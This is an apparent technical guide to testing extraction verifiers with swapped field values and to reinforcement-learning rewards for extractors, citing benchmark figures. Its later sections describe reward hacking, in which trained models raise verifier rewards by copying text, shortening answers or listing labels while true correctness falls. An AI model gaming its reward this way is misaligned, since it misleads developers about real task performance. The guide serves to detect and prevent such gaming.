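Automatic swaps can also produce nonsense. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) describes a program that replaced names in passages of text. A manual check of 200 replacements found 26 broken ones. One replaced the Dutch Empire with a brewery, producing a passage about relations "between the Republic of Indonesia and Samuel Adams Brewery".

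Step 3 is harder when a record contains several facts about the same company. If the developer swaps only the names of the buyer and seller, the record lists Harbour Foods at Northgate's address, and a verifier might detect that mismatch without determining which company is the buyer. An extractor that mixes up the parties may well swap their addresses too, so it's worth testing both with and without the addresses swapped.

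### Scoring the verifier

Two rates describe the result:

detection rate = swapped copies flagged / all swapped copies

false-alarm rate = correct originals flagged / all correct originals

If the verifier gives a score, the developer can also calculate the paired difference for each record:

Δ = score of the original − score of the swapped copy

For a check that ignores which field a value is in, such as the substring check, Δ is zero for every pair. If the verifier outputs only 1 (accept) or 0 (flag), the average Δ equals the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. A verifier that flags half of all records at random therefore has a detection rate of 50% but an average Δ of about zero.

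The developer should report these figures separately for each kind of swap. A sum rule may catch every swap of the subtotal and the total but no swap of names, and an average across all swaps would hide that difference.

*ParseBench-2* uses the same paired difference to test its scoring formulas. Each test makes one change to a correct output, and a critical error must lower the score by at least 10 points out of 100. On forms, the critical errors include swapping the values of two fields and swapping the values of two blocks with the same captions, such as those for an applicant and a co-applicant. The tests for forms also include 34 harmless variations, such as writing a date as 2026-08-23 instead of 08/23/2026, which must leave the score unchanged. Variations like these are also useful for testing a verifier, because a false-alarm rate measured only on neatly formatted originals may be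 too low.

LlamaIndex tuned its formulas until they did well on these tests, so their high scores partly result from that tuning. For the same reason, a developer who changes a verifier after studying its mistakes should retest it on new swaps.

A verifier can also pass a swap test by using what it already knows about the companies. *Judging Against the Reference* suggests a way to detect this. Its test pairs each of two answers with both the original and the altered reference, so each answer is right once and wrong once. For an invoice, the developer could swap the company names in the document and keep the original record, which is now wrong. A verifier that still accepts the record isn't checking it against the document.

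### Swaps that are too easy

Swapping values of different types in a test makes a verifier look better than it is. If the buyer becomes "3 March 2026", a simple type check catches the error. Suppose half of the swaps in a test are of this sort, and a verifier catches all of them but only 20% of the same-type swaps. Its detection rate is 60%, although it misses 80% of the errors that a type check would also miss.

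Even values of the same general type can be too different to make a useful test when swapped. *SFAD* (2026), which describes a method for making language models more factual, includes an example about a footballer with an economics degree from Keio University. The altered version says he earned it at Vitesse Arnhem, a football club in the same passage. Both are organisations named in the source, so a substring check accepts the altered version. But a model can reject it without reading the source, because football clubs don't award degrees. The buyer and seller on an invoice are a better pair, since either company could plausibly fill either role.

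The term "entity swap" can also mean replacing a name with a new one, such as SARS-CoV-2 with canine adenovirus, as in *PlainQAFact* (2025), a test of medical summaries. A substring check would normally catch that replacement, so such a test doesn't measure how well a check detects misassigned values.

### Real titles with the wrong authors

The largest test of this kind concerns bibliographies. A reference is a small record with fields for the title, authors, venue, year and often a DOI, a permanent identifier for the paper. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, collected 2,526 references, of which 1,036 are correct and the rest have one of 14 kinds of fault. They ordered the faults by the lookups a person would need:

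- Easy faults need one lookup at most, such as a DOI that doesn't exist or a year in the future.
- Medium faults require a comparison between fields. For a real title with another paper's authors, the checker has to find the paper and compare its authors with those in the reference.
- Hard faults need a deeper search, as when a title differs from a real one by a word or two.

The swapped authors are a wrong-record error. A program that looks up the title and the authors separately will find both and miss the error, so it's a role-blind check that uses a database instead of the source document.

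The table shows how some of the verifiers did on the 67 references with swapped authors and the 513 correct ones in the main public set. The language models worked from memory, without lookups.

| Verifier | Swapped authors flagged | Correct references flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 94.0% | 15.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.5% | 16.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 71.6% | 70.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 52.2% | 53.3% |
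| GPT-5.1 | 44.8% | 41.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.6% | 5.0% |
| bibtex-updater | 98.5% | 5.1% |

DeepSeek-V3.2 seems to catch most of the swaps, but it flags correct references almost as often. Qwen3-235B and GPT-5.1 also perform close to chance. Across the models, swapped authors were the hardest to detect of the 11 main types of fault, with a median detection rate of 52%. The median was above 80% for most other types.

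The last row shows results for a program by Kim and colleagues that looks up each reference in several databases. They developed it alongside the benchmark and treat its results as an upper limit. None of these figures predicts how well a model would check an invoice, because an invoice verifier is given the source.

### Testing on natural errors

Verifiers can do much worse on errors that nobody planted. Kim and colleagues also tested them on ChatGPT-written references that Walters and Wilder had checked by hand. Twelve of these named a real article but gave the wrong authors. The database program caught 3 of the 12, compared with 98.5% of the planted swaps. GPT-5.1 also caught 3, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 2 of the 11 on which it gave a verdict.

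Chance is unlikely to explain a drop from 98.5% to 25%, even in a sample of only twelve. A planted swap replaces the whole author list with another paper's, but ChatGPT's wrong lists may share some names with the correct ones, which would make them harder to spot.

Natural errors aren't always harder to detect, though. In another set of real faulty references, 79% had more than one wrong field, compared with 13% of the artificially altered ones. The database program caught every reference with more than one wrong field but only 75% of those with one.

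Superficial features can also reveal artificial errors without any fact-checking. Kim and colleagues built a classifier that used only such features, including the length of each field and the number of authors. On four types of fault involving real papers, it caught 47% of the faulty references and flagged 4.5% of the correct ones. A developer can run the same test on swapped records. If a crude classifier can pick them out, the verifier may be relying on the same features.

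Automatic swaps can't produce some natural errors. *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) reports a record whose details came from a sentence about a different dataset, in the source paper's discussion of earlier work. If that other dataset has no record, there are no values to swap in. The best source of natural errors is therefore a sample of the extractor's output that a person has checked field by field.

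### How many flags are right

Misassigned values are rare, so most of a good verifier's flags can be false alarms, as in the earlier example of a judge model. The following illustration uses invented numbers. Of 10,000 extracted fields, 200 are misassigned. The verifier catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 3% of the other 9,800:

- true alarms: 200 × 0.80 = 160
- false alarms: 9,800 × 0.03 = 294
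- share of flags that are right: 160 / (160 + 294) = 35%

In the swap test, a much higher share of the same verifier's flags would be right, 96%, because the test has one swapped copy for each original. To estimate the share for real output, the developer has to combine the two rates with an estimate of how common the error is there.

In this example, reducing false alarms raises the share of correct flags more than catching more errors does. If the verifier caught all 200 misassigned values but kept its 3% false-alarm rate, 40% of its flags would be correct. If it still caught 80% of them but had a 1% false-alarm rate, 62% would be correct.

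The share of flags that are right can be even lower in practice. *Language Models Meet Vibration Testing for LEO Constellation Satellites* (2026) describes an extractor that had to quote evidence for each value it took from test records. A program then checked each quotation for wording that suited the field, such as "abort" for the abort limit. The program flagged and deleted 61 values, but only 8 of them (13%) were wrong.

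False-alarm rates also change. Kim and colleagues found that a shorter prompt reduced GPT-5.1's rate from 58% to 21% on a sample of references. Claude Opus 4.7's rate rose from 7% in May 2026 to 15% in September, although the prompt and the model's name stayed the same. If the false-alarm rate in the example doubled from 3% to 6%, the share of correct flags would fall from 35% to 21%. Developers should therefore repeat the test whenever they change the prompt, and periodically even when they don't.

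### Combining checks

Rules cost almost nothing to run, models cost more, and people cost the most, so it makes sense to use them in that order. Each rule should accept a value, flag it or leave it undecided. If the label beside a supposed due date is "Invoice date", the rule should flag the value. If there is no readable label, the rule should leave the value undecided, and a model then checks it. People review whatever the rules or the model flagged.

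The next table continues the illustration with 10,000 fields. The assumptions are that the rules leave 2,850 fields undecided, 90 of them misassigned, and that the judge model has the same 80% and 3% rates as before.

| Result | Fields | Misassigned |
|---|---|---|
| Rules accept | 7,000 | 10 |
| Rules flag | 150 | 100 |
| Judge accepts | 2,695 | 18 |
| Judge flags | 155 | 72 |

People review 305 fields, of which 172 (56%) are misassigned, and 28 errors get through. With the judge alone, they would review 454 fields and 40 errors would get through.

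The assumption that the judge still catches 80% of the errors that reach it is weak, because the rules have already removed the easy ones. If the judge catches only 60% of the remaining 90, it misses 36. Another 10 never reach it because the rules accepted them, so 46 errors get through, more than with the judge alone. A rule should therefore accept a value only if it checks that the value is in the right field. A rule that checks a sum, for example, should not accept the buyer's name even if the sum is correct.

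Kim and colleagues tested a similar sequence on their references. The database program resolved 882 of 1,119 cases and passed the other 237 to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could make further lookups. Sonnet left 84 of them unresolved, and these counted as flagged. Together the two caught 99.0% of the faulty references and flagged 3.7% of the correct ones. In an earlier run, Sonnet handled every reference itself and could call the database program as a tool. That run also caught 99.0% of the faulty references but flagged 43.1% of the correct ones.

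A model shouldn't be able to override a more reliable check. When Kim and colleagues put the database program's findings in GPT-5.1's prompt, GPT-5.1 caught only 47.8% of the swapped authors, barely more than without them. It tended to treat the mismatches as faults in the databases.

How a program combines several results also matters. Kim and colleagues searched three databases for each title and compared two rules:

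| Flag the reference if | Faulty references flagged | Correct references flagged |
|---|---|---|
| any database lacks the title | 83.5% | 72.9% |
| all three lack the title | 25.1% | 4.9% |

Many real papers are missing from at least one database, so the first rule raises a false alarm for most correct references. The second rule misses most faults because often the title is real but another field is wrong. Kim and colleagues recommend treating a contradiction, such as different authors in the database, as stronger evidence of a fault than a missing entry.

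### Shared blind spots

Like extractors, checks often make the same mistakes, so the share of errors that two checks both miss is usually higher than the product of their separate miss rates. Of the 606 faulty references in HALLMARK's main public set, Qwen3-235B missed 14.0% and DeepSeek-V3.2 missed 8.9%. If their misses were independent, we would expect both models to miss the same reference in 1.2% of cases, or about 8 references, but this happened with 30.

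This can happen even when the checks work in completely different ways. Suppose 100 of the 200 misassigned values in the example are numbers or dates and 100 are names:

| | Numbers and dates missed | Names missed | All missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 20% | 100% | 60% |
| Judge | 5% | 35% | 20% |
| Both, by multiplying the overall rates | | | 12% |
| Both, by adding up the two groups | 1% | 35% | 18% |

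Multiplying the two checks' overall miss rates predicts that 24 errors will get past both, but 36 do, and 35 of those involve names. There are more misses than predicted because names are harder for both checks. To find such gaps, a developer should run every check on the same swaps and count the swaps that all the checks miss.

Reviewing only the flagged fields won't reveal these gaps in live use, so people also need to check some accepted fields. *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* did this for 31 records. The researchers first looked for signs of conflict, such as a value that contradicted its own evidence span, and three of them judged each flag. They then checked every filled field and found that 19 of the 372 values were wrong. All 19 were in one field, where the software had entered "mixed" by default.

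Checking all 10,000 fields isn't practical, and a small random sample may not help. In the illustration above, 28 errors remain among 9,695 accepted fields, so a sample of 300 would contain about one error. Sampling mainly from the fields where the swap test found shared misses is more efficient.

### Errors in the answer key

A swap test is reliable only if the original records are right. If the gold annotation has the buyer and seller reversed, the "swapped" copy is correct and the "original" is wrong. A perfect verifier would flag the original and accept the copy, which would count as one false alarm and one miss. If 2% of the records had this fault, a perfect verifier would appear to have a false-alarm rate of 2%. Errors in the gold annotations could therefore account for much of a measured rate of 3%.

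In *LLM Structured Output Benchmarks are Riddled with Mistakes*, Goh and Mueller (2025) report that every public extraction benchmark they examined was full of wrong or inconsistent annotations. Their examples come from financial news, lease contracts and texts with personal information. They don't give error rates, and their employer, Cleanlab, sells the software they used to find the mistakes. But Kosuri and colleagues also traced many of the disagreements in their clinical-trial study to the reference data.

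Some of the faults concern the fields themselves. The financial benchmark had separate fields for locations and geopolitical entities, and a country could reasonably go in either, so swapping values between them might not create an error. Goh and Mueller merged the two and removed five other ambiguous or overlapping fields. This makes the scores more reliable, but it also removes the fields that an extractor is most likely to confuse, so the corrected version may understate field confusion.

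Output from a strong extractor can't replace a checked answer key. On Goh and Mueller's corrected set of personal information, GPT-5 got 97.9% of fields right, but only 46% of its outputs had no errors.

Models can't reliably check the answer key either. Kim and colleagues found they had labelled some real papers as fake. They then asked three models to label 52 of these papers, along with 80 references that really were faulty. The majority vote was right for 97.5% of the faulty references but only 33% of the real papers, so it would have confirmed most of the wrong labels.

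People can also disagree about what counts as an error. According to Kim and colleagues, the machine-learning conference ICML told its reviewers in 2026 not to count a swapped author list as a hallucinated citation. Under that definition, flagging a swapped author list is a false positive.

Finally, the test software can introduce errors. When Kim and colleagues converted the ChatGPT references to their format, a bug dropped the last author from some of them. The database program then flagged correct references, and flagged some of the wrong author lists for the wrong reason. Kim and colleagues found the bug by examining each false alarm and miss, which is feasible for a swap test with a few hundred records.

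## What happens when an extractor is trained on a check that ignores fields

Developers also use verifiers to train extractors. In reinforcement learning, the extractor produces several answers for the same document, a verifier gives each one a score, called the reward, and the training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that a higher reward means progress on the real task only if the verifier judges correctness reliably. A substring check can't judge correctness reliably because it passes values in the wrong field.

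A common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares the answers in a group with each other. An answer with reward R gets the advantage

A = (R − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If every answer in the group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that document.

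### The same reward for every assignment

Suppose the reward for the Northgate invoice is 1 point for JSON that satisfies the schema plus the substring score, which is at most 1. The correct extraction earns 2 points, and so do the other 23 assignments with a value of the right type in every field. An extraction that gives 3 March 2026 as both the invoice date and the due date also earns 2 points. If a group of eight answers contains five correct ones and three with the buyer and seller swapped, all eight have an advantage of zero, so the extractor will go on swapping the parties about as often as before.

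Swaps can even become more common. Suppose five of the eight answers are correct, two swap the parties and one invents a buyer. The answer with the invented buyer scores 1.91 points and gets an advantage of −2.65, while the other seven each get +0.38. Training therefore makes both the correct and the swapped answers more likely. If training eliminated invented buyers without changing the ratio of correct to swapped answers, swapped answers would rise from 25% to 29% of the total.

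### Indifference and exploitation

In these examples, the right and wrong assignments earn the same reward. The problem is worse if the wrong assignment earns more. Suppose the invoice also prints a 22-character bank account number, which the extractor copies without a mistake 70% of the time. If that field accepts any text, entering "Northgate Supply" there earns full credit every time, so training would favour the misassigned value. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model learns to raise its reward in a way that doesn't serve the task.

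No published experiment seems to show an extractor learning to put values in the wrong fields because its reward ignored fields. It follows from the formula that such a reward is the same whichever field a value is in, but the evidence that models exploit flaws in their rewards comes from other tasks.

In the closest case, *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B to answer questions from a set of passages. The reward was the share of its sentences that a checking model judged the passages to support. Before training, sentences the model wrote itself were unsupported 3.7 times as often as those it copied, so copying was an easy way to raise the reward.

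| Training | Reward | Text copied | Words per answer | Questions declined | Exact-match score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 6.1% | 45.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 0% | 27.6 |
| GRPO with a penalty for drifting from the original model | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 14.7% | 41.8 |
| GRPO with a penalty for copying | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 64.5% | 20.2 |

In all three runs, the reward rose while the answers matched the reference less often. Each penalty stopped one shortcut but made others more common.

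The copying is not a problem here, since an extractor is supposed to copy values from the source. The shorter answers are more worrying. A substring score averages over only the values the extractor returns, so leaving out a doubtful value raises the average.

In the logic puzzles in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026), models had to find a general rule, such as "trains carrying red cars go east", but the verifier checked only whether the answer labelled the given trains correctly. Models trained with this verifier learned to list each train's label instead of stating a rule. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* reports a similar result from a language-model experiment, in which the verifier's reward rose while correctness fell.

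### EAGER's six rewards and a role swap

In *EAGER*, Adjali, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained GoLLIE-7B, an open model for information extraction, to extract events, using rewards that included a substring check. They used seven collections of news, medical, biological and cybersecurity texts. For each event, the model returns a trigger, the word that signals the event (such as "bought"), and the arguments with their roles.

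Their groundedness reward is

groundedness = ½ (share of triggers found in the text + share of arguments found in the text)

An argument counts as found if the text contains that exact string. The second share is the same as the substring score S, so it ignores roles. The other five rewards compare the output with the gold annotation or test its format.

We can see which rewards detect a role reversal by treating the invoice's seven main fields as the roles of one event, with the word "Invoice" as the trigger, and swapping the buyer and seller.

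| Reward | What it measures | Correct | Swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | whether a program can parse the output | 1 | 1 |
| Accuracy | average of six F1 scores | 1 | 0.90 |
| Groundedness | whether the strings occur in the text | 1 | 1 |
| Over-generation | whether there are more events or arguments than in the gold annotation | 1 | 1 |
| Coverage | whether there are at least as many | 1 | 1 |
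| Span precision | overlap with the gold strings | 0 | 0 |

The swap lowers only accuracy. Two of the six F1 scores that make up accuracy are for argument classification, which requires the right role, and both fall to 5/7. The other four don't depend on the role, so the swap doesn't change them.

The over-generation reward does detect another kind of field confusion. If the extractor enters the due date as a delivery date as well, it returns eight arguments instead of seven, and this reward drops to 0.88. The 17 field confusions in the UK funding notices were of this kind.

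The span reward is harder to classify. It compares each argument with the most similar gold string for the same role, so "Northgate Supply" as the buyer has no overlap with "Harbour Foods" and scores 0. But the whole reward is zero unless the extractor returns a string that is too long. A clean swap leaves every string the right length, so the reward is zero with or without the swap.

If the extractor also returns "date 3 March 2026" as the invoice date, the reward becomes active. The overlong date scores 0.42, and the average over the seven arguments is 0.92 with the parties in the right roles and 0.63 with them swapped. Taken literally, the rule also gives a perfect extraction a lower reward than an extraction with an overlong date, so the code may differ from the description.

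Adding the groundedness reward also changes which mistakes cost most. The accuracy reward is 0.90 for a swap of the parties, and it is also 0.90 for an extraction that misreads the total as 1,700.00 and gets everything else right. EAGER standardises each reward separately within a group of four answers and then adds them up. Suppose two of the four answers are correct, one has the swap and one the misreading:

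| Answer | Accuracy | Groundedness | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (two answers) | +1.00 | +0.58 | +1.58 |
| Parties swapped | −1.00 | +0.58 | −0.42 |
| Total misread | −1.00 | −1.73 | −2.73 |

Training on accuracy alone would discourage the misreading and the swap equally. Adding groundedness makes training discourage the misreading far more, even though the swap puts two values in the wrong fields and names the wrong company as the payer.

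### Fewer role errors with a role-blind reward

Despite this, role errors fell when Adjali and colleagues added the groundedness reward. They started with the accuracy and validity rewards, added each of the others separately, and finally used all six. The scores are averages over the six F1 measures and the seven collections.

| Rewards | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Accuracy and validity | 27.36 |
| with groundedness | 28.73 |
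| with over-generation | 28.78 |
| with coverage | 28.45 |
| with span precision | 28.99 |
| All six | 30.79 |

They also counted errors by type. They define role confusion as extracting the right string from the text but giving it the wrong role. Every other configuration made between 1,693 and 2,534 fewer of these errors than the starting configuration, but also left out more arguments. The increase in missing arguments was largest with groundedness, at 2,422, and was 956 with all six rewards.

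These are counts, so a model that returns fewer arguments can have fewer role errors without being better at assigning roles. The ratio of the classification score to the identification score partly corrects for this, because it covers only arguments the model located correctly. The next table gives the share of those arguments with the wrong role, estimated from the published scores.

| Collection | Accuracy and validity | With groundedness | With over-generation | All six |
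|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiEvents | 20% | 11% | 12% | 16% |
| PHEE | 26% | 9% | 10% | 12% |
| CASIE | 27% | 10% | 11% | 17% |
| Genia11 | 8% | 6% | 6% | 5% |
| Genia13 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| MLEE | 12% | 8% | 11% | 12% |
| M2E2 | 27% | 17% | 15% | 8% |

So the share of wrong roles also fell on six of the seven collections. But the two middle columns are almost the same, although one reward checks for strings in the text and the other only counts events and arguments. Neither reward is likely to have taught the model what the roles mean. More probably, both discouraged it from returning doubtful arguments, which most often had the wrong role.

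The results on CASIE, a set of cybersecurity reports, fit this explanation. Adding groundedness lowered the identification score from 23.60 to 18.54, but it lowered the classification score only from 17.12 to 16.77. The model seems to have dropped mostly arguments that had the wrong role.

The results differ on PHEE, a set of reports about drug side effects, where the identification score rose slightly, from 62.40 to 64.07, while the classification score rose from 46.17 to 58.24. The model may have stopped entering the same string under several roles, such as "treatment" and "drug". This would raise the classification score with little effect on identification if the scorer counts repeated strings only once for identification. Or the model may have become better at choosing roles.

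If role errors fell in EAGER, the accuracy reward is the likely source, since it was present in every run and penalises wrong roles. No run used groundedness alone, or only groundedness and validity, the pair available to a developer without gold annotations. EAGER therefore can't show what a role-blind reward does by itself.

An improvement in F1 wouldn't show that the groundedness reward helped, either. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) examines training in which coin tosses decide the reward. Even this can improve a model's performance if the model can already partly do the task, because some of the random updates happen to reinforce useful behaviour. A fair test of groundedness would need a comparison run with a random reward.

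The gain from groundedness is also uneven. Groundedness raised F1 on four collections and lowered it on three, and two-thirds of the total gain came from M2E2, a set of news texts. Without M2E2, the average gain falls from 1.37 points to about 0.5. The paper gives two scores for the full system on M2E2, 46.09 and 41.33, so differences of a few points there may not mean much.

The groundedness reward wasn't especially effective at reducing hallucinated strings, which fell by 152 to 196 in every configuration, including those without that reward. Adjali and colleagues also note that requiring exact strings doesn't prevent arguments from being attached to the wrong event, which is a wrong-record error.

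Two other parts of EAGER made more difference than any single reward. The first makes the answers in a group vary more, so that they are less likely to all earn the same reward. Each prompt includes descriptions of ten event types that don't occur in the text, and EAGER uses a different ten for each answer in the group. Without this step, F1 fell from 30.79 to 22.54. The step wouldn't fix a reward that ignores roles, because answers that differ only in their roles would still earn the same reward.

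The second is a set of annotation guidelines, which explain each event type and role. Llama 3.1 8B wrote them from ten example texts that contain the event and fifteen that don't. Without the guidelines, F1 fell from 30.79 to 22.61, more than twice the gain from the four additional rewards. For GoLLIE-7B without the new training, F1 fell from 16.35 to 5.81. This is better evidence that clear field descriptions help than SAP's experiment, which changed several things at once, although the F1 covers triggers as well as roles.

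The guidelines themselves contain values in the wrong field. The guideline for side effects describes the "subject" as the person or entity affected, but its examples of subjects include a type of lymphoma. The same lymphoma also appears, correctly, as an example of the disorder being treated.

### Rewards that compare fields with gold annotations

A reward can avoid these problems by comparing each field with its gold value. Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *SO-Bench*, an Apple benchmark for extracting JSON from images, trained a small model with this reward:

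- −0.1 if the output isn't valid JSON
- m² if it is valid and satisfies the schema
- 0.8m² if it is valid JSON but doesn't satisfy the schema

Here m is the share of gold fields that appear in the output with a matching value. On the invoice's seven main fields, swapping the buyer and seller gives m = 5/7 and a reward of 0.51, while misreading the total gives a reward of 0.73. Unlike EAGER's combined rewards, this one penalizes the swap more than the misread total.

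The measure m can miss values placed in fields that should be empty, because it checks only the fields in the gold record. If that record omits the delivery date field, an extractor could add a date of 2 April 2026 and still score 1. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't penalise additional fields. A model can learn to exploit this sort of measure. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that a model trained to write critiques learned to produce far too many of them, because its reward measured only how many of the human critic's points it covered.

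Although the reward was sensitive to fields, it had little effect on field accuracy. Training with it on 14,000 examples raised the share of outputs that satisfied the schema from 58.7% to 72.0%, but the share of matching fields only from 45.6% to 47.1%. Ordinary training on the same examples, in which the model learns to reproduce the gold output, raised matching fields to 54.9%. Feng and colleagues suspect that their 3-billion-parameter model wasn't capable enough to learn much from its own attempts.

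In *From Recognition to Reasoning*, Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) trained a model on receipts with 19 fields, many of which don't apply to a given receipt. When the gold and extracted values both exist, the reward is their similarity. Separate fixed rewards apply to correctly leaving a field empty, filling a field that should be empty, and leaving out a value. Copying another date into a delivery date field that should be empty would therefore lower the reward. For line items, the program pairs extracted and gold items by the similarity of their text, but only accepts a pair if the amounts agree to within 0.05. If the model swapped the prices of two clearly different products, neither would match.

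Having gold annotations doesn't guarantee that a reward uses the fields. In Hu and Wu (2025), in *RL-Struct*, a small model learned to write recipes as JSON. Its reward has five parts, with these weights:

| Part | Condition | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | the output is valid JSON | 1.0 |
| Structure | all required field names are present | 1.0 |
| Format | the output uses the expected code block | 0.5 |
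| Correctness | the text overlaps with the reference answer | 0.5 |
| Length | the output is neither too long nor too short | 0.1 |

The format score is at most 0.8 and the length score only deducts points, so the maximum is 2.9. An answer with the right field names and entirely wrong values still earns 2.4, or 83% of the maximum. The overlap score Hu and Wu use to report accuracy compares the words of the values and ignores the field names. If the training reward does the same, an answer that swaps the buyer and seller on an invoice would still earn all 2.9 points, because the words are the same. Recipes rarely have two fields whose values could be swapped unnoticed, so this matters less for their task than for invoices.

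A swap between fields also lowers the reward less when the reward scores a longer text. The *Infinity-Parser2 Technical Report* (INF Team, 2026) describes a model trained to convert whole pages to text. Its reward depends 30% on where the model located each type of content and 70% on how closely the page's text matches the reference. Exchanging two company names on a 2,000-character page changes about 30 characters, so it would lower the reward by only about 1%.

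### Rewards that depend on the field without gold annotations

Many developers choose a substring check because they have no gold annotations. Several other rewards also need no gold annotations, but depend on which field a value is put in. The ones below are based on checks that work outside training, and most have not been tested directly as rewards for extractors.

**Contrast with swapped copies.** The reward is the paired difference from the swap test, which is a judge model's score for the extractor's answer minus the judge's score for a copy with two values swapped. It should be positive if the answer is correct and negative if the answer has the buyer and seller reversed.

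The invoice's seven main fields need five swapped copies, so each answer takes six judge calls, and a group of eight answers takes 48. The difference is also not very informative when both versions are wrong, such as when the extractor invented both names, so the substring check is still necessary. A borrowed delivery date needs a separate copy with that field blank.

A developer can also use swapped copies to train the judge. *CLIP-Event* (2022), which trained a model to match images with descriptions of events, made incorrect descriptions by moving each participant to the next role. In an example with an agent, an entity and an instrument, the injured man moved from entity to agent. If an event had only one participant, the program picked a wrong role from a record of the roles that an extraction system tends to confuse. Training on swapped copies requires originals that are mostly correct.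 If 5% of them already have the parties reversed, 5% of the pairs teach the judge the wrong answer.

**Forced choice.** The program asks a verifier forced-choice questions and rewards the extractor if the verifier's answer matches the extraction. Asking about all five pairs in both orders takes ten calls. The questions don't depend on how the extractor assigned the values, so the program can reuse the answers for every extraction in the group that contains the same values. With this reuse, the design needs far fewer calls than scoring swapped copies.

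A verifier that guesses between two options will approve a wrong assignment half the time. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) found that adding options reduces rewards for lucky guesses, and that plausible wrong options give the model useful difficult cases. A question about the three amounts on the invoice could list all six ways to assign them to fields. A verifier that is consistently wrong does more harm than one that guesses, because training will teach the extractor the same mistake.

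A few annotated documents can yield many training questions for such a verifier. *Reflective Agreement* (2025) turned 1,047 annotated examples from CASIE into 15,466 exercises, each of which involves identifying the role of one given argument. Because these exercises reuse the same texts, they are less varied than 15,466 exercises from separate texts would be.

The three accounting rules take almost no compute to run, and as a reward they would penalise 22 of the 24 assignments. But they would still give full reward to an extraction that swaps the parties or repeats a date, and they would penalise correct extractions of unusual invoices.

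If the checking program skips a rule when a value is missing, an extractor can earn full marks by leaving out the total. Deducting points for every blank instead gives the extractor a reason to fill fields that should be empty. Hemmer and colleagues designed their schema with clear arithmetic relationships between fields, which gives the rules more to test. However, when they used these rules to choose from 16 answers per receipt, many more receipts passed but hardly any more were correct. Training repeatedly selects answers in a similar way, so it could have the same result.

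Some training methods reward the answer that the model gives most often. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) explains that these methods assume consistent answers are usually correct. That assumption can be badly wrong for misassigned values. If a confusing layout makes the extractor swap the parties in six of eight answers, training rewards those six and pushes the extractor towards making the swap every time.

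*SCRIBES* (2025) instead used another language model's extractions as the answer key while training a model to write extraction programs for groups of similar web pages. This reward depends on which field each value is in, and it requires only one additional extraction per page. But the trained model can learn the other model's field errors, including any that come from an unclear schema.

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, the shortcut disappeared when the verifier also required the answer to work on a disguised version of the same puzzle. A similar reward for invoices would swap the two company names throughout the document and require them to swap in the extractor's answer. This requires a second extraction. It would catch an extractor that relies on memorized information about the companies, but would miss one that always enters the first name on the page as the buyer, because the names in that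 extractor's answer would swap too.

A developer can run a swap test on any of these rewards before training with it. A reward that gives the swapped copies full marks isn't ready to use. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends testing verifiers in general before any model trains on them. It looks for defects by feeding a verifier many test outputs, including JSON for software calls.

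During training, people can check a sample of the answers. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* describes a method that uses these checks to correct the direction of training. In the paper's language-model experiment, the method reversed the fall in correctness. Checking a sample takes reviewers' time, but far less than annotating every document. For an extractor, the reviewers should mark each field separately, because a single mark for the whole invoice would lower the advantage of nine correct values when two others were swapped.
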